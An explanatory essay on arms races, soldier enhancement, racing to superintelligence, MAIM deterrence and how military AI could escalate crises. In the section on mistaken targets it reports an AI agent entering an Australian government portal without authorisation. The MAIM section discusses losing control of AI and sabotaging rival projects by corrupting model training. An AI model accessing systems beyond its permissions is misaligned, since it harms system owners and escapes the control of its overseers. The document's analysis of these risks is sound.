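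Chinese military writers take the subject seriously. Matthews and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, report that Chinese military leaders include biotechnology among the new "strategic commanding heights", and that military institutes have invested in brain interfaces, performance enhancement and genetic engineering. This is good evidence of interest and spending, but it doesn't show that China has produced an enhanced soldier.

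BGI, a large Chinese genetics company, also has a documented link to the armed forces. InternetUA's *Китай може перетворити генетичні дані американців на біозброю* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, summarises an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The analysis found that BGI had worked with the military on more than a dozen studies, some of which used an army supercomputer to examine the genetics of Tibetans and Uyghurs. The military also helped BGI develop a prenatal test. Matthews and colleagues cite a 2021 report that BGI and the military had used data from the test in work on improving "population quality".

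Data on Tibetans might help an army choose or treat soldiers for service in the Himalayas. But selecting people this way is much easier than engineering them, and none of these studies shows that anyone has edited a soldier's genes. The American government put three firms linked to BGI on a trade-related list in October 2026, but its reason was forced labour in Xinjiang.

### Consent under orders

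The French armed forces' Defence Ethics Committee would prohibit genetic enhancement of soldiers, as well as any change to the mind that affects a soldier's free will when firing. Its *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) covers only enhancements that cross "the body barrier", such as implants, modafinil and slow-release caffeine, so it does not cover an exoskeleton that needs no surgery. Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said the policy accepted Iron Man's suit but not Spider-Man's genetic mutation. For the enhancements it covers, the committee wants the armed forces always to seek reversible methods.

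The French committee decided not to judge enhancements one by one, although CNN's *French army gets ethical go-ahead for bionic soldiers* (2020) made its opinion sound like approval for particular devices. The committee wrote that research "must not be inhibited", in case France fell behind. A state can consistently study enhancements that it forbids its forces to use, but the research would also let it reverse the ban sooner. The committee looked only about ten years ahead and expects periodic reviews.

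Consent is difficult to ensure in the military because soldiers must follow orders. French soldiers have a legal duty to obey and must accept certain vaccinations. The committee makes consent the rule for enhancements but allows justified exceptions, and it warns about social pressure. Even a firm right to refuse may not mean much if soldiers who refuse lose their place in a unit.

Matthews and colleagues argue that American forces should keep their power to require medical treatments such as vaccines. That power is easier to defend for vaccines than for enhancements, since a vaccine protects a soldier and the people around him from a known disease. One argument for requiring enhancements is that a drug that keeps a soldier alert can also keep him alive, and that armies already order people to risk death. Unlike a dangerous mission, however, a permanent change to the body stays with a soldier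 after he leaves the army.

A cloned or edited child could not have consented. At 18 the child might want to be a teacher instead of a soldier, and a state that wanted a return on its investment would then have to force them to serve. This would be wrong even if the science worked perfectly.

*Enhanced Warfighters*, an American study of the ethics and law of enhancement, urged people to consider such questions before the technology arrives. Lawmakers have hardly begun to address them. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, to adopt a non-binding Declaration on Human Cloning. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain and China voted against it because they wanted to allow the cloning of embryos for medical research, though neither was seeking to allow cloned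 babies.

No arms-control treaty deals specifically with enhanced soldiers. The Biological Weapons Convention covers germs and toxins, so it does not obviously apply to a person with altered genes. National law is sometimes stricter. Since 2021, for example, Chinese criminal law has prohibited implanting an edited or cloned human embryo.

### Could the claims themselves start a race?

They could, because a state decides whether to arm based on what it believes about its rival. The British and German planners warn that augmentation could lead to "a new arms race". Yet the foreword to their paper claims that unnamed potential adversaries are already developing such capabilities and will not follow the same ethical rules. The planners also write that countries may have to use augmentation or lose influence and security to those that do. Their paper is not official policy in either country, but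 an official who wanted a bigger programme could quote it.

Commentators are less careful. Blaze Media's *Our military is playing God in a race against China* (2026) makes unsourced claims about Chinese and Russian experiments and argues that America is upgrading its soldiers because otherwise the enemy will do it first. It also imagines a veteran whose blood the government has permanently reprogrammed, although DARPA wants the effect of its cells to be temporary. In Russia, Zelentsov's *Ахилл XXI века* ("Achilles of the 21st Century", 2026) presents decades of American military medicine as a quest for an invulnerable super-soldier. Such articles can lead readers on each side to believe that the other has already started upgrading its soldiers.

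A false belief that a rival is engineering soldiers would be hard to correct. Satellite photographs eventually showed the Americans that they had overestimated the Soviet missile force, but satellites cannot detect gene editing, and the same laboratory may serve both patients and soldiers. Scientific papers, trial registrations and procurement notices from military hospitals would be much better grounds for a response than another official's warning.

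So far the claims seem to have led to more articles than actual programmes. France's ethics opinion can't have been a reply to Ratcliffe's article, though IFLScience mentioned the two together. France published the opinion on 4 December 2020, according to IRSEM (2021), a French defence research institute. That was the day after his article appeared, but the committee had already debated the opinion in July. The $11.3 million award for blood cells has nothing to do with embryos, and is less than a thousandth of the Pentagon's request for autonomous systems.

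The long wait should also make it easier to avoid a race to engineer embryos. In the arming game described earlier, holding back while the rival armed was worth 1, so a state had to be more than 50 per cent confident of its rival's restraint to justify holding back. But if a rival's secret cloning programme can't produce a soldier for 19 years, the state has time to look for evidence and respond in other ways. Holding back alone might then be worth 1.9, and about 9 per cent confidence would be enough.

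Governments would have much less time to wait with drugs or blood treatments, because an army could issue them soon after developing them. A government that hears a rumour that a rival's pilots are taking a new stimulant may be tempted to skip some safety tests on its own version, and its pilots would bear the risk even if the rumour was false.

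## Do arms races make war more likely?

Historically, disputes have been two or three times as likely to become wars when both sides had been arming quickly beforehand. Most disputes that followed an arms race still ended without a war, though, and researchers disagree about how much of the added risk the weapons caused.

### Counting disputes and wars

Political scientists have mostly studied this question by comparing how often serious disputes between states became wars with and without a preceding arms race. Wallace (1979) began the modern debate with *Arms Races and Escalation*, and Diehl (1983) disputed his result in a reply with the same main title. Sample (1997) tried to settle the matter in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*. Miller (2025) reproduces their tables in a lesson for his students and adds his own count.

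| Count | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace found a much stronger link between arms races and war than the other studies did, and his method explains much of the difference. To measure an arms race, he smoothed each power's military spending over time and multiplied the two growth rates together. He wanted the product to be high only if both powers' spending was growing fast, but rapid growth by one power can be enough to raise it. If one state's spending grows by 25 per cent a year and the other's by 4 per cent, the product is the same as if both grew by 10 per cent.

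Wallace also split the world wars into pairs of opponents. Counted this way, a war between three states and four others becomes 12 wars, all following the same general build-up. One of his cases was the Soviet Union against Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over. Erich Weede raised doubts in 1980, as did others, and Miller thinks Diehl's critique covers the main objections. Wallace never made his arms race measure public, and his critics couldn't reproduce it.

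Diehl redid the count using 86 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, of which 12 led to war. Thirteen of the disputes followed an arms race, and three of those led to war, compared with about 1.8 expected by chance. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten. But 13 cases are too few to rule out a real effect, and the rate of war was still nearly twice as high after an arms race as in the other disputes.

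Sample's larger count used Diehl's measure of arms races, and a difference as large as hers would arise by chance only about three times in 10,000. She found a positive link between arms races and war with every measure and set of disputes she used. Leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars barely changed the results.

Miller used newer data on confrontations between long-standing rivals, and counted a confrontation as a war if fighting between the two sides killed at least 1,000 people. His rates are close to Sample's, though he is still adjusting his measure of build-ups. The same rivals appear repeatedly in his data (the United States and Cuba at least seven times between 1960 and 1986), so a simple significance test overstates the strength of the evidence. Of his 200 wars, 180 began without a prior mutual build-up.

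All four counts cover only disputes that occurred, so they leave out any that an arms race prevented. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals who don't race have 50 disputes and four wars, while 100 pairs who do race have ten disputes and two wars. Then 20 per cent of disputes become wars after a race, compared with 8 per cent without one, even though the pairs who raced had half as many wars.

In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) identified arms races between rivals from 1816 to 1993 separately from their disputes. Rivals in arms races had more disputes and more wars than other rivals, when they should have had fewer disputes if arms races deterred conflict. This is the best evidence in the debate that arms races do not keep the peace, at least when the weapons are conventional.

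### Which came first?

States arm when they expect a war, so an arms race can precede a war without causing it. If two neighbours quarrel over a province, both buy artillery in the spring, and go to war in the autumn, a researcher will record an arms race followed by a war, even if the neighbours would have fought just as soon without the new guns.

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample by asking whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. The link is direct if the new weapons themselves tempt or frighten one side into attacking. It is indirect if the race breeds mistrust or strengthens hardliners, who then handle the next crisis badly. It is spurious if an underlying dispute, such as a quarrel over a province, causes both the race and the war. In that case, disarming would save money but would not make war less likely.

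There is some evidence that quarrels drive arms races. Rider's tests in *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* suggest that states race when they are competing over something important and are unsure about each other. Those conditions could lead to war with or without a race. Gibler and his colleagues tried to account for hostility that could cause both races and wars by using a statistical model that treats disputes and wars as separate steps, and they still found a link between arms races and war. But such a model can only account for hostility that the data captures.

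Motives are especially hard to measure. Two neighbours' military budgets can rise together without either arming against the other. Nioutsikos, writing about Greece and Turkey, blames this difficulty for what he considers a stalemate in the research.

Studies of military spending in general have reached different results. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, followed 161 countries over 75 years and found no increase in conflict soon after a country raised its spending. A 12 per cent rise in spending was associated with a 2 per cent lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. Countries were in conflict in 26 per cent of the years in the data, so this is a fall of about half a percentage point.

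Benmelech and Monteiro reason that countries arm when they expect trouble, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is, so the true effect is probably at least as peaceful as the estimate. This is a good reason to doubt that any build-up soon leads to war. The bias could also run the other way, because a country that grows richer can afford a bigger army and may have fewer rebellions. Most of the decline in conflict was within states, and the main analysis shows no clear effect on wars between states.

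They also looked at pairs of states. An 11 per cent rise in a pair's combined spending was associated with a 5.3 per cent lower probability of conflict ten years later, but only when they counted indirect conflict, such as backing the other side's enemies. That result is based on 61 conflicts. A gradual rise in combined spending is also a poor measure of two rivals arming against each other as fast as they can, so the result contradicts Gibler and his colleagues less directly than it might seem to.

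Their most worrying finding is that once a war started, the same 12 per cent rise in spending went with 1.8 per cent more battle deaths a year, while the spender's own losses fell by 3.4 per cent. So arms can make wars deadlier even if they don't make them more likely.

### When a build-up is justified

Lord Grey, who had warned the King about the German fleet as British foreign secretary, later blamed the arms race for the First World War. The peacemakers of 1919 agreed and made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. But as History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts, the 1930s seemed to prove Grey wrong, because France, Britain and the United States had failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. If the three countries had armed faster, they might have prevented the Second World War, or at least had a better chance of winning it early.

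In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser addresses this disagreement by asking whether a build-up is the state's best way to protect itself. If it is, arming is the right choice even though it may provoke the rival, because the alternatives are worse. For policy purposes, a build-up is dangerous when the state had a better option and arming leaves it less safe than restraint would have.

In the naval race before 1914, Britain had a much stronger case for building warships than Germany did. Germany's fleet could not protect it from the French and Russian armies, and building it made Britain an enemy. Both countries would have been safer if Germany had not built its fleet, but it could have been disastrous for Britain not to build.

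A build-up is easier to justify when attacking is easier than defending, or when new technology makes a state's existing weapons obsolete. Nobody knows yet whether either is true of military AI. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) expect smaller wars to speed up competition in military AI by showing what works. They think the effect on the likelihood of a war between great powers depends partly on whether the technology favours attackers.

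The Cold War is the usual example of an arms race that did not end in direct war. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and each had good reason to fear what would happen if it alone stopped. But four decades of peace between two states can't show that the risk was low. If the chance of war had been 2 per cent every year, they would still have had a 45 per cent chance of avoiding it for 40 years. Kempkey and colleagues credit successful, "and sometimes barely successful", management of a high risk for keeping the period's proxy wars from escalating. That management depended on leaders who could talk to each other and had hours to decide.

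### Fighting before the race is over

War can also start because a state finds it too expensive to keep arming. James Fearon, a political scientist, objected in 2011 that Richardson's equations don't model states as making decisions. In Fearon's model, states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They either arm until neither wants to attack, or fight at the outset because arming that much would cost too much.

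A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later, whereas a pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall an attack that seems imminent. In 1914, German generals worried that a Russian army programme due to finish in 1917 would leave them unable to win, though historians disagree about how much this influenced the decision to go to war.

It is not obvious why the two states would fight rather than bargain. Suppose they dispute a territory that yields 100 a year for two years, and the winner of a war keeps it from then on. War costs each side 10. The stronger state has a 70 per cent chance of winning this year but only 30 per cent next year, because its rival is arming fast. Fighting now is worth 130 to the stronger state (70 per cent of 200, minus 10) and 50 to the rival. Splitting the yield 70 to 30 in both years would give them 140 and 60, so both would be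 better off.

The rival cannot commit to that split. Next year the declining state would get only 20 from fighting, so the rival could offer it 20 and keep 80. Even if the rival gave up all of this year's yield to keep the peace, the declining state would end up with a total of 120. Fighting now would get it 130, so it fights. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war that both sides would have given something up to avoid.

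The result depends on the numbers. If the rival gives up the first year's yield and the stronger state is less than 75 per cent sure that its rival will overtake it, the stronger state does better by waiting. If each side would lose 100 in a war instead of 10, fighting now is worth only 40, and the rival can easily offer more than that.

### Racing to dominant AI

Some people expect advanced AI to shift power far more abruptly than battleships or missiles did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed the most competent people at practically all mental work, and superintelligence would be far better. If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, progress might speed up so much that a lead of a few months became decisive. President Trump's version of this view is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the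 Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the beliefs needed to conclude that a state should race: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that the state's security depends on who controls it, and that some other state is racing or about to. Under those beliefs, the choice is again a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's table, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

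Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this view underrates the risks of racing, including the risk that people lose control of the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that any race carries a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −20 to everyone. Racing alone is then worth 1.6, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If the rival races, racing is worth −0.2 and holding back is worth −2. These payoffs turn the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt described earlier, in which a state should race only if it expects its rival to. If two racers cut more corners than one, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 20 per cent when both race, holding back is better even when the rival races, at −2 against −2.4.

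The case for racing depends on how likely the rival is to race and how dangerous a race would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be warranted against a rival that was certain to race, but they think no rival is certain to, and that when one state races, its opponent becomes more likely to do the same. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also note that the United States has allowed some exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, which a government in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. Chinese leaders could be racing in secret, but the missile gap shows the danger of assuming so without evidence.

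Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the danger of losing control of AI as an argument for racing. In 2024 he wrote that with a healthy lead, the United States could use some of it to make AI safe and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes China would not start a preventive war before the Americans finished. It also assumes that an American government would want to use its lead for safety work, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for safety. A government also can't safely use up part of its lead unless it knows how large the lead is.

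### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, described a form of deterrence that they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They hoped to turn the threat of preventive attack into a reason for restraint.

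The argument begins with a state that sees a rival making an all-out bid for superintelligence. The rival may dominate everyone else if it succeeds and keeps control of its AI, and everyone is in danger if it loses control, so the state has a reason to stop the project in either case.

A state can sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance because AI projects depend on staff, computers and power supplies that an enemy can reach. It could start by spying and then secretly corrupt the training of the model. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's power or cooling systems with malware and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The rival can foresee this, and if it expects to lose the project before finishing it, it gains little by starting. Since each side can do the same to the other, neither makes the bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought this already described the position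 of the leading AI powers.

The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) is a play on mutual assured destruction, but MAIM requires a state to act before any harm occurs, based on a forecast of what its rival's software will be able to do. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss.

It is hard to define the point at which a state would act against a rival's AI project. Even a ban on letting AI improve AI would be hard to apply because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI coding agents already have a crucial role in building new AI. They add that AI can't be counted like missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. A state might sabotage an ordinary commercial project by mistake, or let a rival advance in steps that each seem too small to fight over. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clear in advance how they would respond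 to destabilising projects. This would help, but each government would want the limit set where its rival would reach it first.

Projects may also be hidden or dispersed. If a state has a 70 per cent chance of finding a rival's project and a 70 per cent chance of stopping it once found, about half of such projects will succeed. Destroying a data centre doesn't erase what the researchers know, and they can keep copies of a model elsewhere. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes relying on espionage and more openness between rivals in response. That is plausible while the leading projects need enormous data centres, which satellites can photograph. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave much less to sabotage.

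A more basic objection is that the victim might retaliate. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are even less likely to take the risk. In the example of preventive war, the prospect of heavy losses and doubt about the coming shift in power were each enough to keep the peace. Both would also make a threat of sabotage hard to believe, so the race might continue.

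But Rendall and his co-authors don't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The pressure to strike would depend on what superintelligence could actually do. Fearon has argued that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent enemy, and others think spies would soon copy any breakthrough. A state that believed either would have less reason to strike. But in a crisis, fear alone might be enough to make a government strike, even if it was mistaken.

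Hendrycks and his co-authors respond to the worry about retaliation by arguing that quieter sabotage should be enough, so bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Specialists disagree about whether cyberattacks would work. Secrecy is also a problem, because a threat deters only if the rival believes it, but demonstrating a cyberweapon shows the rival what to repair. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

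Some opponents of racing leave room for deterrence. In their 2025 paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list international cooperation and "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" among the alternatives to a race. Such measures would have to take account of Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between China and the United States. If China blockaded the island for reasons unrelated to AI, it would also cut off the chips that American AI projects need, and Washington might not be able to tell whether the blockade was aimed at those projects.

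## How could military AI turn a crisis into a war?

Military AI could leave governments less time in a crisis to find out what has happened and talk to each other. It could also misidentify a target, mislead the people who rely on it, set off an opponent's automated systems, or make leaders more willing to use force. No two major powers have been through a crisis with AI in most of their weapons and headquarters, so the evidence comes mainly from older automation, experiments and war games.

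### Decisions faster than leaders can follow

Suppose one state starts using software that finds and strikes targets in minutes instead of hours. Its opponent's missile launchers might be destroyed before a minister could approve a response, so the opponent lets local commanders respond without approval, and later lets software respond under preset conditions. The first state sees this and does the same. If a patrol boat then sinks in disputed waters, the two forces could exchange fire several times before either cabinet meets.

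*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that if several states have policies of automatic retaliation, an accident or a false alarm could become a full-scale war before anyone intervenes.

Speed can also make a government rash even if it has automated nothing. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that a state that fears losing quickly may escalate sooner. Suppose responding to a false alarm would do a state 100 units of harm, and waiting for confirmation of a real attack would do it 25. It should respond only if it is more than 80 per cent sure the attack is real. If faster weapons raise the harm from waiting to 100, it should respond once it is more than 50 per cent sure, on evidence it would earlier have thought too weak.

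Some of the automation already exists. According to Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, a warning of a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula would probably pass from sensors through automated processing and networked command systems before it reached a person. Each layer speeds up the warning but also gives an attacker something else to interfere with.

It is much less clear that governments would automate the response. Leaders dislike giving up their freedom to choose, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out, and armed forces want systems that work. A key obstacle to the American military's adoption of AI is that it is hard to test fully. Autonomous systems might even give governments more time. For example, a state that can accept losing its forward drones has less reason to shoot first than one with pilots in the air.

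A country can defend itself quickly and still take its time deciding whether to go to war. A ship has seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, but its government can take days to decide whether to bomb the base that launched it. The danger comes mostly from automating retaliation, or from a government believing it will lose its own missiles if it waits.

### Mistaken targets

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery had received no reply to the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. Ten days later, another Patriot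 battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started the cascade, and a habit of relying on the automatic settings made it worse.

The Patriots also had far more chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft than to intercept an enemy missile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one, a system must identify friendly aircraft almost perfectly to avoid shooting any down.

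The Patriot case is a flawed model for how a war might start, because the dead were British and American and nobody in London or Washington thought the other had attacked. The war had also already begun, and crews were expecting missiles. In a peacetime crisis, crews would normally have stricter orders about when to fire, but any aircraft they hit might belong to the other side.

A closer comparison is the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In this case, more automation might have saved the passengers.

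The United States and Iran had already fought at sea that year, yet the shootdown did not lead to a full-scale war. Later that month, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its long war with Iraq. This is good evidence that even a terrible mistake need not lead to war when the governments involved don't want one. An accident is more likely to start a war if the victim believes it was deliberate or was already looking for a reason to attack.

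AI agents can also act across borders without weapons. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal without authorisation, although nobody had ordered it to. As an American ally, Australia could treat such an intrusion as a company's failure. If a Chinese company's agent did the same to an American military supplier during a crisis over Taiwan, Washington might take it as preparation for an attack. Even a truthful denial from Beijing would not settle the question, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would also deny it.

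### Trusting the machine too much

A person who checks each of a machine's recommendations can catch its mistakes only if he is willing to disagree with it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. The crew of the Vincennes made something like the second error.

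Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. Most then received advice from a "team member", described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer.

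People changed their answers after AI advice 23 per cent of the time. They did so about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and also more often when the adviser was supposedly well tested. The rate was 18 per cent among people who had got every practice question right and over 25 per cent among those who had got none right.

Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from an algorithm. The chance was 25 per cent for people who knew a little about AI and 16 per cent for those who knew the most. The researchers think a little knowledge makes people overconfident, so a short introductory course for soldiers might do more harm than good.

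Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because the advice was often right. The participants were also untrained members of the public, and no lives were at stake.

A later study by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin partly addresses this. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original survey. This time they measured how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, using only the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves. The cadets did this in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimate that cadets followed the AI in 8 per cent of the trials in which it was wrong, and the public in 18 per cent.

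This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, and knew more about AI. They were also students answering a survey for a small amount of course credit, under far less pressure than a Patriot crew with a minute to decide.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, and keeping a right answer doesn't show aversion to algorithms. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, which would make about 519 trials with AI advice. The study counts 516, so it seems to have included nearly all of them.

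### How many false alarms get through?

A worked example shows why even a few percentage points matter. Suppose an air-defence system examines 10,000 contacts (aircraft, ships or other objects its sensors pick up) a day and wrongly reports one in 10,000 as a threat, which makes one false alarm a day. If a human reviewer catches 99 per cent of these, one gets through about every 100 days. If two such systems face each other across a border, one side acts on a false alarm about every 50 days.

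The table shows what happens if the reviewers are rushed or trust the machine too much. The rates are chosen for illustration.

| Situation | Share of false alarms caught | One system lets one through | Two systems let one through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 99% | Every 100 days | Every 50 days |
| Hasty review | 90% | Every 10 days | Every 5 days |
| Over-trust | 50% | Every 2 days | Every day |
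| Hasty review and ten times as many contacts | 90% | Every day | Twice a day |

The last row most resembles a crisis, when both sides deploy more aircraft and ships and reviewers have less time for each. But even careful review leaves a 45 per cent chance that at least one false alarm will get through on either side during a 30-day crisis.

A more accurate machine doesn't necessarily reduce the number of false alarms that get through. If engineers cut the error rate tenfold, to one in 100,000, the system produces a false alarm only every ten days. But a reviewer who has seen the machine be right for weeks may relax and catch 90 per cent of them instead of 99, so one false alarm still gets through every 100 days. There is some evidence that people behave this way. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with automation that was constantly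 accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Adding a second reviewer who also catches 99 per cent would reduce the rate to one in about 27 years for each system, but only if the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. They may well make the same mistakes, because both look at the same screen. The missing reply from the Tornado misled both the software and the crew.

After a false alarm that isn't caught, a commander might send up a fighter to take a look, or he might fire, depending on his orders. The arithmetic gives how often people will act on an error, but whether that error leads to war depends on what they are allowed to do and how the other side responds.

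### When two automated systems meet

Two rival systems might each work as intended and still make a crisis worse when they interact. Suppose one navy programs its armed drones to shadow any vessel that comes within ten kilometres, and its rival programs its own to call for support when something shadows them. Neither rule is aggressive, but together they could draw large numbers of armed drones into a strait within hours.

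Whether an exchange of automated responses dies down depends on how strongly each side's system reacts to the other's. If each response triggers an average of 0.5 further responses, there will be about two in total, counting the first. If the average is 0.9, there will be about ten. Above one, the number keeps growing until something else stops it, much as in Richardson's runaway arms race. Each side can test its own system, but not how the two systems interact, because the other side keeps its settings secret.

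The usual comparison for how military AI could escalate a crisis is the "flash crash" on the American stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them within another 20. According to the official report, a fund's trading program was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a rate that depended on trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Others have disputed how much of the crash the fund caused, but nobody had set any program to crash the market.

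*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the 2010 flash crash to explain how autonomous weapons could set each other off, and notes that a market crash costs only money. Another difference is that exchanges could intervene in the market. An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. In a war, no one can pause both sides, and the sinking of a ship can't be undone.

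In other ways, war is less like trading than the comparison suggests. Thousands of programs trade in the same market all day, and each trade takes a fraction of a second. A drone has to fly to its target and can run out of fuel or ammunition, and its owner can usually spot a problem in time to recall other drones. The closest military equivalent to a flash crash is probably in cyber operations, where software acts on software and distance hardly matters.

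*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a much worse outcome, in which leaders who want to look tough during negotiations program stricter rules into their drones. One violation triggers an automatic response, which violates another rule, and so on until a global war kills almost everyone. This scenario is not a forecast, and it requires governments to remove nearly every means of stopping their own machines. But the first step is plausible, because players in a war game did something similar.

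### RAND's war game

RAND published the game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future in which the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against a China that dominated East Asia, and everyone had autonomous systems. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, recounts the moves.

China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. The United States and Japan then held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous, while China only watched.

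China next blockaded a single Japanese port with one destroyer, on the advice of its AI. The American players could not see the point of it. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The allies sent aircraft and ships to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of the uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. When play ended, the American side was considering attacks on Chinese carriers.

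Yuna Wong, who led the wargaming project, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring, but the first human deaths made it "a different game". To signal resolve, the players also changed how autonomous their systems were. This could be dangerous if the opponent missed the signal and the systems stayed on those settings.

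RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The published moves support this only in part. China's AI suggested an odd blockade that the Americans couldn't interpret, but people made the decisions to sink the submarine and to fire missiles in return. Misunderstanding and the ease of attacking uncrewed vehicles seem to explain the escalation at least as well as speed does. RAND also judged that it is safest to have people make the decisions and machines operate in the field, and riskiest to have software make quick decisions while people are in the field, where its mistakes kill them. The allies were closer to the safer arrangement, but that arrangement let China set the pace.

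The game was one exercise with one set of players, who had to imagine how future machines would behave. It can show that a path to war is possible, but not how likely it is.

A later experiment gives some reason for doubt. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games that CSIS ran in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played a fictional country whose nuclear-armed rival was threatening an ally. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same information, except that only one group knew how much AI the rival had. The rival followed a script that became more violent each round, whatever the players did.

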